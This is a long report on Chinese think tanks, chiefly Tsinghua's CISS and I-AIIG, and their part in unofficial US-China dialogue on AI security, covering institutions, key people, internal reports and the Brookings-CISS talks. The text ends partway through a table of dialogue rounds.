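# Chinese think tanks in unofficial US-China dialogue on AI security

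## What track-two dialogue is and who makes AI diplomacy in China

On 11 and 12 February 2026, more than 40 Chinese and American experts met in Munich and discussed, among other things, what "loss of control" means. The phrase roughly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, run the dialogue series together, and this was its fourteenth round, according to CISS (2026).

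Such meetings are track-two dialogue, or unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and other experts who do not speak for their governments. Since 2018, Chinese universities, state institutes and scientists have set up centres that study artificial intelligence together with international strategy and relations with the United States. Their staff take part in these talks and advise Chinese officials. The two governments held one official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they established a government dialogue on the subject. It is hard to tell how much the unofficial talks contributed to the official ones, partly because much of the advice Chinese leaders receive is secret.

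### The three tracks

Diplomats classify contacts between countries by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments, from summits to meetings of civil servants. In track 1.5, serving officials meet outside experts but attend in an unofficial capacity. Track two involves no serving officials. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, uses these definitions, and *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, uses much the same ones. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "track two" in the early 1980s, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), although the practice is older.

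Official and unofficial dialogue can be hard to separate in practice. From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts held a semi-official, or track 1.5, dialogue on nuclear weapons, in which government officials and serving officers took part "in their private capacity". The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid for almost all of it, according to Pacific Forum (2024), one of the organisers.

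Track-two participants usually know their government's position well but have no duty to defend it, and the USIP staff argue that this can make it easier to get past an impasse. Chinese participants have less freedom. *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec 2024), a study for the Berlin institute MERICS, found that Beijing expects think tanks to keep to official talking points abroad, including in track 1.5 and track-two meetings. *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (Wu 2025) calls their position "guided autonomy", meaning that they supply background on foreign countries and propose specific policies, under the principle that the Communist Party commands diplomacy.

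This makes candour difficult to interpret. One of Grünberg and Stec's examples is Zhou Bo, a former senior colonel and a senior fellow at CISS, who wrote in the foreign press that China was restraining Russia from using nuclear weapons. A scholar who departs from the official line may be showing courage, but the authorities may also have tolerated the remark because it is useful, or arranged it. Grünberg and Stec think arrangement is more likely when the intended audience is foreign, as it always is in track two.

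### How unofficial talks can reach policy

Nothing that experts agree on in track-two talks binds a government, so any effect depends on their ideas reaching officials. R. David Edelman, a former American official with seven years in the Brookings-CISS talks, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can look for overlap between two countries' policies while the governments keep "total deniability". Edelman also said that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies.

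In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior US official described an example of such testing. In the exercise, players from two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, had to deal with a weapon that had killed the other side's pilot because of an algorithm's error. They soon saw that neither country would believe the other's claim of an accident unless safety standards and transparency were already in place. The official thought this had persuaded the Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough. The group then drafted guidelines for testing military AI and investigating accidents.

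Participants then take the results home. Before a round in Thailand in May 2024, the American team met Pentagon officials who worked on policy and emerging technology, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that former officials can also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and that one could only hope the same happened on the Chinese side. Espionage may also convey the results. The former senior official assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind because a report through intelligence channels would arrive faster.

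People also carry ideas when they change jobs. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the talks around 2020, just after leaving office. Retired officials like Shanahan bring contacts and a sense of what a ministry could accept. In China, people also move the other way, from research bodies into ministries. Yin Hejun, for example, went from deputy party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to minister of science and technology, though his career is not an example of a track-two participant taking office and applying lessons from the talks.

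Officials may also borrow wording that experts have already settled on. Some dialogues openly aim for this. In October 2025, former officials and experts from both countries produced a "Consensus Agreement" on the digital economy with recommendations for their governments, published by the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that by the spring of 2024 the Brookings and CISS teams had reached a common understanding that humans must keep control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the same decision, Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The similarity is suggestive, but the sequence alone does not show that the leaders'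 staff took the idea from the experts, because the two governments could have arrived at such a simple principle by themselves.

One participant in the Thailand round told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the seven results of the November 2023 Biden-Xi summit if track-two talks had not first made officials on both sides comfortable with the subject. This is plausible, and the participant knew the process from inside. But the participant spoke anonymously and had a stake in the matter, and confirming the claim would require testimony from the officials who prepared the summit.

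The best-known Cold War precedent, the Pugwash conferences, leaves a similar doubt about whether unofficial talks change policy. The conferences brought American and Soviet scientists together from 1957, when they had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* traces their role in the debate over missile defence, drawing largely on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. American scientists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would speed up the arms race and tempt each side to strike first in a crisis. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Soviet participants had access to the leadership, and in 1972 Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended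 sites. However, Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed directly to Soviet leaders, and thought it about equally likely that the leaders had simply lost faith in the technology and gave up little by signing.

### Three kinds of Chinese host

American institutions looking for a Chinese partner have many to choose from. A directory for 2022 listed 1,928 active think tanks in China. Grünberg and Stec divide Chinese think tanks by how closely they are tied to the Party and the state.

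Official institutes are units of a ministry, another government body or the Party, and are run by a Party secretary with a formal rank. The China Institute of International Studies, for example, has about 200 employees and works directly under the Foreign Ministry, which recruits the institute's leaders from former ambassadors. Much of its research is never made public. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, has ties to the Ministry of State Security. Official institutes have the most direct access to decision-makers and the least freedom to depart from policy, at least in front of outsiders. Grünberg and Stec say a privileged few may debate frankly inside them.

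University centres have more say over their research. They include CISS, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) in Shanghai. Their parent universities supervise them, but money can come from elsewhere. A grant from a private investment group launched the Chongyang Institute at Renmin University in 2013, and two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the Brookings-CISS dialogue. Grünberg and Stec think the university's Party committee probably interferes little in Chongyang's daily work, but the committee can veto activities and start disciplinary proceedings. University centres have less automatic access to officials than a ministry's own institute does. Wu notes that personal networks matter as well as institutional channels, and a university can gain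 such networks by hiring retired diplomats and officers.

Non-profit think tanks, which Grünberg and Stec call "civil" think tanks, have no staff on the public payroll and rely on donations, fundraising and commercial work. They must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. Under a system introduced in 2017, each also needs a sponsor, either a government unit or a federation of social scientists, which reviews its staffing, seminars, ideological work and foreign exchanges. A think tank that loses its sponsor can lose its legal existence. Nine Party and state bodies, including the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, issued guidance for these think tanks in May 2017, according to The Diplomat's *What Kind of Think Tanks Does China Want to Establish?* (2017). Civil think tanks have the least direct influence on policy and often struggle to obtain data.

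Independence from the state can still be an asset in talks with foreigners. The Center for China and Globalization, a private body in Beijing, explains Chinese positions abroad and tries out ideas on foreign officials without committing the government. Grünberg and Stec advise caution about its independence, because its founder sat on the council of an association that the Party's United Front Work Department guides. Wu goes further and describes foreign policy organisations that appear non-governmental as "white glove" institutions of the party-state.

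Travel abroad has become harder for all of them. An earlier State Council guidance let universities plan academic trips without asking the government first, according to British Council's *China relaxes controls academic and research staff travelling overseas*. By October 2023, Chinese think-tank scholars at a seminar in Beijing were complaining that they needed approval to travel or even to deal with foreigners. In 2025 some state employees, including teachers, had to hand in their passports, according to Semafor's *China limits state employees' overseas travel* (2025). The authorities also restrict travel by senior researchers at public educational institutions and have since extended the permission requirement to AI specialists at private firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. A Chinese delegation to Munich or Geneva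 therefore probably has some degree of official consent.

The new travel controls also affect who can speak about the technology. China-US Focus has pointed out that most participants in track-two talks on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* says the controls apply to engineers at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who would be the obvious people to add to these talks.

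### Internal reports

Chinese scholars can tell officials what came out of a meeting by writing internal reports (*neican* in Chinese), which are confidential policy papers for leaders at various levels. The reports reach those leaders through dedicated channels, without having to go up through the ordinary bureaucracy, as The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* explains.

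*Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao 2022) traces how scholars' reports reach China's top leaders, using interviews with officials, scholars and university staff. A report is normally about 6,000 words long. It describes a problem, proposes solutions and names the bodies that should act. The scholar gives it to the think tank's patron, to a local Party office or to the state news agency Xinhua, any of which can pass it to the General Office of the Party's Central Committee in Beijing. Editors there choose and shorten reports for classified journals that circulate among the top leaders. A leader who wants something done writes a comment, known as a *pishi*, on the report, and the departments concerned must then respond.

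Grünberg and Stec counted 29 "national high-end think tanks", which can skip the lower steps and report directly to the General Office. Even so, a report may get no further than a leader's secretary, who decides which of the many submissions are worth the leader's time, according to *China's Foreign Policy Research Institutes*. Scholars also brief ministries and the Party's policy groups in person.

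Before the 2010s, few academics outside government had access to this system. One of Zhao's interviewees, whose work later drew comments from several Politburo members, did not know what a *neican* was when a ministry first asked for one in 2013. Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?* calculated that universities submitted 8,878 reports in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021, and that Party offices at central or local level adopted just under half of those submitted over the period. These figures cover every subject, from botany to foreign affairs. Scholars have good reason to write the reports. Some research organisations pay up to 100,000 yuan, nearly an average academic's yearly salary, for one that earns a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, and universities may count such a comment as equal to an article in a leading journal.

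Secrecy helps the writer, because the Party expects franker criticism in an internal report than in print, and an author who annoys a leader risks little beyond never hearing from that leader again. But it also makes influence very hard to measure. Outsiders cannot read the report or the leader's comment, and a favourable comment does not guarantee a change in policy. Zhao's official sources worked in provincial and city offices, so how reports are collected is better documented than how top leaders receive them.

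### Which Chinese bodies handle AI diplomacy

An idea also has to reach the right department, and several in China have a claim to handling AI. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, at which the two sides agreed to start a government dialogue, the China analyst Matt Sheehan describes what each department does. He warns that turf wars are hard to see from outside and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The table shows the main division of work.

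| Chinese body | Role in AI policy | Subject on which Sheehan would approach it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy worldwide | International and multilateral governance |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Coordinates AI policy between ministries | AI development and governance in general |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces binding AI rules | Mandatory testing and standards for the most advanced models |
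| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees industrial uses and much technical standard-setting | Practical applications and industry standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises top leaders on science and funds major projects | The scientific direction of AI and its long-term effects |
| Ministry of Finance | Has little direct role in AI policy | None in particular; a possible co-leader of the delegation |

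The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates AI, and its head has the title "coordinator for AI affairs". That is a change from May 2024, when the department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation to Geneva. Sheehan considers the arms control department the better choice.

The planning commission's role is less visible. Sheehan believes that the leadership asked it to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT showed how far China lagged behind the United States, but no one announced the assignment, and it is unclear how the coordination works. The public evidence is indirect. Since mid-2023, the commission has been the second signatory on key AI regulations. It also has a link to US-China economic talks through its former head, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is the usual counterpart of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

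Bessent's role also explains how the Finance Ministry became involved. Vice Minister Liao Min reportedly took part in talks with him to set up the AI dialogue before the leaders met in Beijing. So the ministry's involvement depends on its working relationship with the US Treasury and very little on expertise in AI.

The Cyberspace Administration, by contrast, runs the compulsory registration and testing of AI models, and two bodies under it have published a risk framework that covers loss of human control. But its main concern for years was political content online, and as far as Sheehan knows, its staff have little experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials. Sheehan thinks that people with power throughout the system often lack the experience or inclination to talk to Americans, while those best placed to do so often have little influence. A university centre can be useful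 to both groups if its staff know the Americans and can also write internal reports.

None of these ministries is obviously responsible for military questions. The Foreign Ministry's delegation in Geneva in 2024 included the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration, the science and industry ministries and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. It included no military body, although participants in the unofficial talks had been discussing AI in weapons and nuclear command for years.

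## From 2018: Tsinghua University founds two centres for AI and international security

Chinese defence researchers discuss AI with civilians and foreigners at Tsinghua University in Beijing, although no military body joined the Geneva delegation. On 1 July 2026, CISS held a seminar there on the risks of military AI. According to CISS, the guests included people from the Academy of Military Sciences, CICIR and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

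Tsinghua founded CISS on 7 November 2018 and approved a second centre, I-AIIG, in April 2020. CISS works on security and relations between the great powers, while I-AIIG works on rules for AI, often with United Nations bodies. Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, also sits on CISS's academic committee, and Xiao Qian is a deputy head of both centres.

### How CISS works

According to the directory On Think Tanks, CISS aims to advise policymakers on security problems and improve foreigners' understanding of Chinese ideas and policies. In its own profile, CISS says that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". Americans who meet its staff are therefore talking to employees of an institution with an openly national purpose, as one would expect under the "guided autonomy" that Wu describes.

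The university keeps control through a five-member management committee. Its director, Xiang Botao, is deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Party committee. The other members are the Party secretary of the School of Social Sciences, the heads of two offices that administer research, and the secretary-general of the university's fundraising foundation.

According to the list CISS published in late 2026, a separate academic committee has 11 members, six of them from outside Tsinghua. They include Wang Jisi, who founded Peking University's institute for international strategy, and Wu Shicun, who founded the National Institute for South China Sea Studies. Another member, Yao Yunzhu, is a retired major general who joined the Chinese army in 1970, earned a doctorate at the Academy of Military Sciences and later spent a year as a visiting fellow at Harvard, according to APLN's *Yunzhu YAO*.

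CISS has a small staff, listing a director, three deputy directors, 13 other researchers and eight office staff. These 25 people include two non-resident fellows and four doctoral students, and several of the remaining 19 have other jobs at the university. The Foreign Ministry's China Institute of International Studies has about ten times as many staff.

CISS gives titles to people who work elsewhere, including at least 16 non-resident fellows. Most of the fellows are attached to its China Forum, a programme for exchanges with foreigners. Lu Chuanying, for example, helps to run a research base on cyberspace governance at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Gu Dengchen works at AliResearch, the research arm of the technology company Alibaba. Zhao Minghao, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, is also a China Forum expert. Because so many appointments are shared,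 there are probably fewer separate people in this field than the number of Chinese centres suggests.

CISS's programmes include one on AI and international security, one on AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and one on the water of the Lancang-Mekong river. Its *Research Center for International Security Governance* looks for principles that all countries could share, and complains that Washington habitually sees China's growing influence as a matter of geopolitical competition.

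CISS's *2025 Public Opinion Survey Report Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) was the third in a yearly series in which the centre promises foreigners an "unfiltered" view of Chinese opinion. *Taiwan, Chips, and the War in Ukraine* (2026), by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, summarises another CISS report. That report ranks external threats to China by likelihood, consequences and how far Beijing can manage them, and it puts the Taiwan Strait first. So at least one foreign government reads CISS for clues to Chinese thinking.

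In January 2026, the centre published a paper on the meaning of "loss of control" of AI, a term that CISS says has no settled definition in Chinese writing. CISS published a longer study, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), that summer. In September 2026, it released an episode of its podcast on AI in US-China relations, which covered loss of control and cyberattacks.

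The seminars probably matter more for policy than the publications do, because they bring together people from different parts of the Chinese state. CISS (2026) reported that nearly 30 experts, including some from CICIR and the National Defense University, came to a forum on AI and security on 14 January 2026. By 30 October the centre's main seminar series had reached its 105th session, on AI and biosecurity.

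In October 2026 CISS also received the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York body that runs track-two talks, as well as researchers from Singapore and the European Union and a delegation from Walmart. The committee and the researchers from Singapore both discussed AI governance, according to CISS's *Events*.

CISS also trains possible successors to its scholars. Students and young professionals run a programme called CISS Youth, which organises lectures and an annual forum and pays for outstanding members to attend international meetings "as the voice of China". Two student associations work alongside it, one devoted to exchanges with young Americans. The centre's youth programme co-hosted a first China-US youth leaders' dialogue on energy in the city of Tangshan from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to CISS's *Young Talent Programs*. A government body, the city's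 foreign affairs office, planned the event.

### Who pays for CISS

CISS relies mainly on donations. Donors can pay for salaries and offices, commission research, endow a chair or send Chinese scholars abroad, according to CISS's *Support Us*. In return, they can receive advice and training in international strategy, invitations to some seminars and introductions to leading Chinese experts. CISS may also name a room or a public event after them.

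The appeal mentions no donors or sums, and On Think Tanks has no information on the centre's business model. A few backers of particular activities are public, including the two foundations behind the Brookings dialogue and the Hong Kong-based China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF). CUSEF supported the security forum that CISS held in Beijing in March 2025, according to CUSEF's *Events and News*.

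The secretary-general of the Tsinghua University Education Foundation, which has raised money from Chinese and foreign donors since 1994, sits on the management committee. Gifts to CISS may well pass through the foundation, though this is only an inference from the committee's membership.

The budget, the balance between Chinese and foreign money, and the share of research that ministries commission are not public. The ministries' share would be the most useful to know, because a centre that depends on ministry contracts has regular access to officials and a reason to tell them what they want to hear. One that depends on private gifts may have neither.

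### I-AIIG and the United Nations

The second centre, I-AIIG, is closer to the technology. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs its academic committee. Other members include the Chinese computer scientist Gao Wen and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the best-known Western scientists to warn about losing control of AI. Xue Lan's two vice deans are Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian.

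According to its *Overview*, I-AIIG also aims to raise Tsinghua's influence on policy and to give "intellectual support" to China's part in governing AI worldwide. I-AIIG reported that Xue said at a symposium in April 2021 that the institute put forward suggestions for how China should take part.

I-AIIG has built many of its partnerships with UN agencies, while CISS mostly deals with foreign think tanks. In December 2020, I-AIIG held its first international forum with support from the UN Development Programme and 70 guests from governments, companies, universities and international organisations, according to its *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020*. The UN Development Programme also supports I-AIIG's competition for young people who use AI to work on the UN's development goals. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, is another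 partner.

In April 2026 I-AIIG became the host of a hub of the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching arm. I-AIIG's *UNU HUB* describes such a hub as a formal agreement through which an outside university works with UNU's 13 research institutes. Tsinghua and UNU had earlier signed a memorandum that provided for the hub, according to UNU.

The hub's staff are to study the risks and ethics of AI, train policymakers and young people, and hold international forums. They also plan a dual master's degree for students who want careers in international organisations. Liang Zheng coordinates the work with Jaimee Stuart of the UN University's institute in Macau, which oversees all three hubs in China, according to the United Nations University (2026). The priority is helping developing countries. The hub's stated mission does not include weapons or US-China relations.

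The two centres' trips to Geneva in the summer of 2026 show how they divide their work. CISS (2026) reported that its delegation took part in UN consultations on AI in the military domain from 15 to 17 June, and that its members also attended track-two talks that week. According to I-AIIG, it was in Geneva on 6 July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where it and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss think tank, held an official side event on scientific cooperation.

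The split is useful to Tsinghua because the subjects carry different political risks. A UN agency can work with I-AIIG on ethics and training without appearing to take sides in a military rivalry. A former American general who wants to discuss nuclear command can go to CISS. Xue and Xiao have posts at both centres, so information can easily pass between them.

### Diplomats and scholars

CISS owes much of its standing to its founding chair, Fu Ying, whose government career gave her an unusual range of contacts to offer foreign guests. She joined the Foreign Ministry in 1978 and served with UN peacekeepers in Cambodia in 1992. She was later ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, then vice minister of foreign affairs from 2009 to 2013. From 2013 to 2018 she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was its spokesperson,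 according to CISS's *FU Ying*.

CISS no longer lists Fu among its committee members or staff, although she keeps the title of founding chair and remains active abroad. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 she said that China and the United States should tackle AI risks together, according to Zhao Ziwen's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*. In October 2026 she led the Chinese delegation to the Arctic Circle Assembly in Iceland. CISS's news item about that trip calls her the centre's director, but the director in late 2026 is Da Wei.

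Da made his career at CICIR, a state think tank, rather than in the diplomatic service. He took his doctorate there and worked there for more than two decades, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Da Wei*. He studies American foreign policy. His years at CICIR must have taught him what officials want from a report. CICIR's researchers still attend CISS's seminars. No public source shows how often Da writes for the leadership.

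Xiao Qian's career links the different fields on which track-two dialogue depends. She was a diplomat from 2003 to 2014 and served in the Chinese embassies in Russia and Britain, where she rose from third to first secretary. In 2015 she moved to the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, where part of her work concerned the spokesperson's office. Fu was then both the committee's chair and the spokesperson, so the two very probably worked together.

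The same year, Xiao began helping to set up a new institute for global strategy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research body. There she organised several series of meetings with Americans, including a "High-level Experts Dialogue" and a joint project between think tanks, according to CISS's *Xiao Qian* (2020). She therefore had experience running unofficial talks before she came to Tsinghua in January 2019, two months after CISS opened.

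Xiao Qian helped to build both centres at Tsinghua. As of late 2026, she is deputy director of CISS, vice dean of I-AIIG and dean of the university's Office of International Affairs. She has attended the dialogue with Brookings and two other series of US-China talks, was a main organiser of I-AIIG's international forum and started CISS Youth, according to CISS's *XIAO Qian*.

On 18 May 2026, three days after the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing ended, Xiao moderated a CISS seminar on where the two countries could cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI. CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) lists participants from the army's National Defense University and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Xiao already knew the American experts from years of talks and knew the Foreign Ministry from the inside,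 and was now also hearing from military and technical advisers. It is not publicly known whether an internal report followed, but few people were better placed to write one or to explain the resulting Chinese position to Americans in terms they would recognise.

Xiao's career is also limited as evidence. She left the ministry as a mid-ranking diplomat, and former colleagues may listen to her without acting on what she says. Her official biographies mention no technical training in AI, and such training matters more as the talks move from general principles to testing models.

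Sun Chenghao's access depends less on government service. He is a CISS fellow, heads its US-EU programme and has written a history of the US National Security Council, according to *Sun Chenghao*, a profile by the American technology think tank ITIF. He can also explain American politics to his roughly 900,000 followers on Weibo, the Chinese social media platform.

His foreign connections are unusually broad for a scholar of his generation. He was a visiting scholar at Yale Law School in 2024 and a visiting fellow in 2025 at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation that also sponsors US-China talks. He belongs to the Munich Security Conference's group of young leaders and held a fellowship in arms control negotiation in 2025 and 2026, according to ChinaFile. Three weeks after the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, he wrote for ITIF that their dialogue needed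 more participants, including non-governmental ones. The proposal is sensible, and people in his position would gain from it.

Xue Lan, by contrast, has spent his career on science policy inside the university. He helped lead Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, eventually as dean. He now heads I-AIIG and Schwarzman College, an international residential master's programme at Tsinghua. According to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, he also belongs to a UN committee of experts on public administration. He has a role in CnAISDA, the network that represents China among AI safety institutes.

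Xue's most important post for this subject is outside Tsinghua, as chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance. The Ministry of Science and Technology backs the committee, which drew up the country's general principles for AI before the first detailed laws. The post gives Xue a recognised place in the policy process that Xiao and Sun lack, but it also made him a target when he spoke to an American audience in the spring of 2026.

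### Xue Lan on Capitol Hill

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion in the US Capitol on whether AI threatens human survival. Xue and Zeng Yi, the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video at 7 a.m. on 30 April, Beijing time. The other panellists were Max Tegmark and David Krueger, two scientists from North American universities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Some later accounts wrongly date the event to May.

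A serving senator chaired the event and anyone could watch, so it was not track-two dialogue in the usual sense. It gave the American public a rare chance to hear one of the Chinese scholars who normally speak to foreign experts in private.

Sanders asked whether countries had come together effectively to deal with the threat. Xue said that they had tried but that their efforts were fragmented. He gave three reasons: nobody knows how large the risks are, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics keeps the leading AI countries apart. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains a transcript.

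Asked about China, Xue said the authorities learn by doing. They began with broad principles, passed general laws on data and cybersecurity, and then wrote rules for particular technologies, such as the measures on generative AI. They accept that a rule may have gaps and correct it later. Xue said that officials and companies should work out the risks together instead of playing "cat and mouse", and that heavy punishment should be reserved for clear dangers to the public. He admitted weaknesses in the system but did not mention political censorship, long the internet regulator's main concern.

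Xue's most disputed remark was that the idea of a US-China AI race is an "inaccurate narrative", because an unexpected innovation elsewhere could overturn the present ranking of companies. The real race, he said, was a worldwide one to build safe and reliable models. He accepted that the geopolitical rivalry exists, but wanted the two countries to find "safe zones" within it, above all joint work on safety standards and technical protocols. He also asked them to help poorer countries gain access to AI. A week later, I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) listed his proposals more specifically, adding mutual recognition of standards and shared systems to monitor risk.

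The argument about the race is only partly convincing. An outsider might overtake today's leaders, but governments act on the companies that exist now, and most of the strongest are American or Chinese. The case for safe zones does not depend on this argument, because rivals can have a common interest in avoiding an accident even while each tries to win.

Xue sounded different at home. In an interview with the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, published at the end of July, he praised Xi's foresight and saw little reason to expect more from the United States on AI governance at present, according to Pekingnology. But he still ranked loss of control as the most worrying kind of risk and said that humans must keep ultimate control. His tone suited each audience, as Grünberg and Stec would predict, but his technical concern was the same in both places, so it is more likely to be his own.

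The audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists, and the reaction elsewhere in Washington was mostly hostile. Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals" to tell Americans how to regulate AI, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Fox News pointed to Xue's position on the ministry-backed committee. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's approach a dangerous fantasy, and *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, from the conservative think tank AEI, cited the editorial with approval. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, Semafor reported.

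Xue is not independent of the Chinese state, as his critics said. His official role also makes his views worth hearing, because a scholar without one could say little about what Beijing might accept. Bessent reportedly took part in the talks that set up the government dialogue, so he did not oppose all contact. He publicly objected to foreigners shaping American rules, and he would have had less reason to object to a closed meeting of experts.

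Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) noted that Sanders had broken with both parties' view of AI as a race against China. There is no sign that the discussion changed the governments' plans. Sanders said during the event that AI safety already seemed to be on the agenda for the Beijing summit, so the panel cannot have put it there. On 11 May he welcomed the coming talks and urged the two presidents to let leading scientists share technical information and draw up "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*.

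## 2019 to 2024: the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the first government talks

The dialogue between CISS and Brookings grew out of a conversation at Tsinghua's eighth World Peace Forum in July 2019. After a special session on AI governance, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, then chair of CISS, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. The first round followed in October. Xiao Qian gave this account at a public discussion recorded in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

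Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue at Brookings, traced its origins to about 2018. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best players of the board game Go, had recently shown how fast AI was improving, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. In an arms race, each government invests more in a weapon because its rival does, and the two may end up in a war that neither wanted. Meserole and his colleagues hoped that a channel of communication would make the two governments less likely to misread each other. They started with just the United States and China because, as Meserole saw it, rules on nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and spread from there.

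### How the dialogue works

The teams regularly meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings, although the first round was in Beijing. Most rounds last a day and bring together more than 30 people. In their accounts, the two hosts do not say how much the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the talks. Minderoo's founder, the Australian Andrew Forrest, wants armed forces to use AI under the slogan "no harm to citizens".

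Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, chaired the early rounds. They were still chairing the dialogue in April 2022, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Round VI of US-China AI Dialogue on Security* (2022). Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, later took over the American delegation. By September 2023 he had left office and was speaking at the dialogue. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian has taken part since the beginning and shares the lead with other scholars.

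Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (April 2024) names 17 members of the CISS team. Most are CISS staff or university scholars, including a specialist in military law and an engineer who studies how people work with computers. Two are retired senior colonels who worked at the army's National Defense University, and one, Liu Chong, heads an institute at CICIR, the think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

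Zhu Qichao, of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, is notably absent from the list. He had given the closing remarks for the Chinese side in Milan six months earlier, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Americans have also brought a researcher from a military university, Jackie Kerr of the Pentagon's National Defense University, who moderated a session in Bali in 2024. Neither Zhu nor Kerr makes policy, but both work for defence institutions, so the talks are closer to the two militaries than the phrase "unofficial dialogue" suggests.

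Most of the other Americans come from think tanks and universities. They include Ryan Hass and Melanie Sisson of Brookings, R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic moderated a session in Milan and spoke twice in Bali. No one on the named Chinese team comes from a comparable company.

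At first the participants kept both the discussions and their conclusions confidential. Meserole thought this eased the pressure because nobody had to perform for an audience. Before the early rounds, each side also sent the other memos on how it understood a topic. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail the most useful. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand these failures and will rush unsafe systems into service, they have a reason to compromise on safety themselves, and the same is true in reverse. A memo in which the other side describes the dangers weakens that reason, although it cannot show that the other side's armed forces will act on what its scholars know.

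The pandemic stopped the meetings abroad after two rounds, and the teams continued by video. Meserole said they were lucky to have met in person first, because dinners and side conversations had already built some trust. The pace slowed from three rounds in the first year to five over the next three years, then recovered to three in 2024. The table gives the dates that can be established.

| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
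|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2019 | Beijing | Military AI and possible limits on it |
| 2 | February 2020 | Munich | The same |
| 3 | October 2020 | Video | The same |
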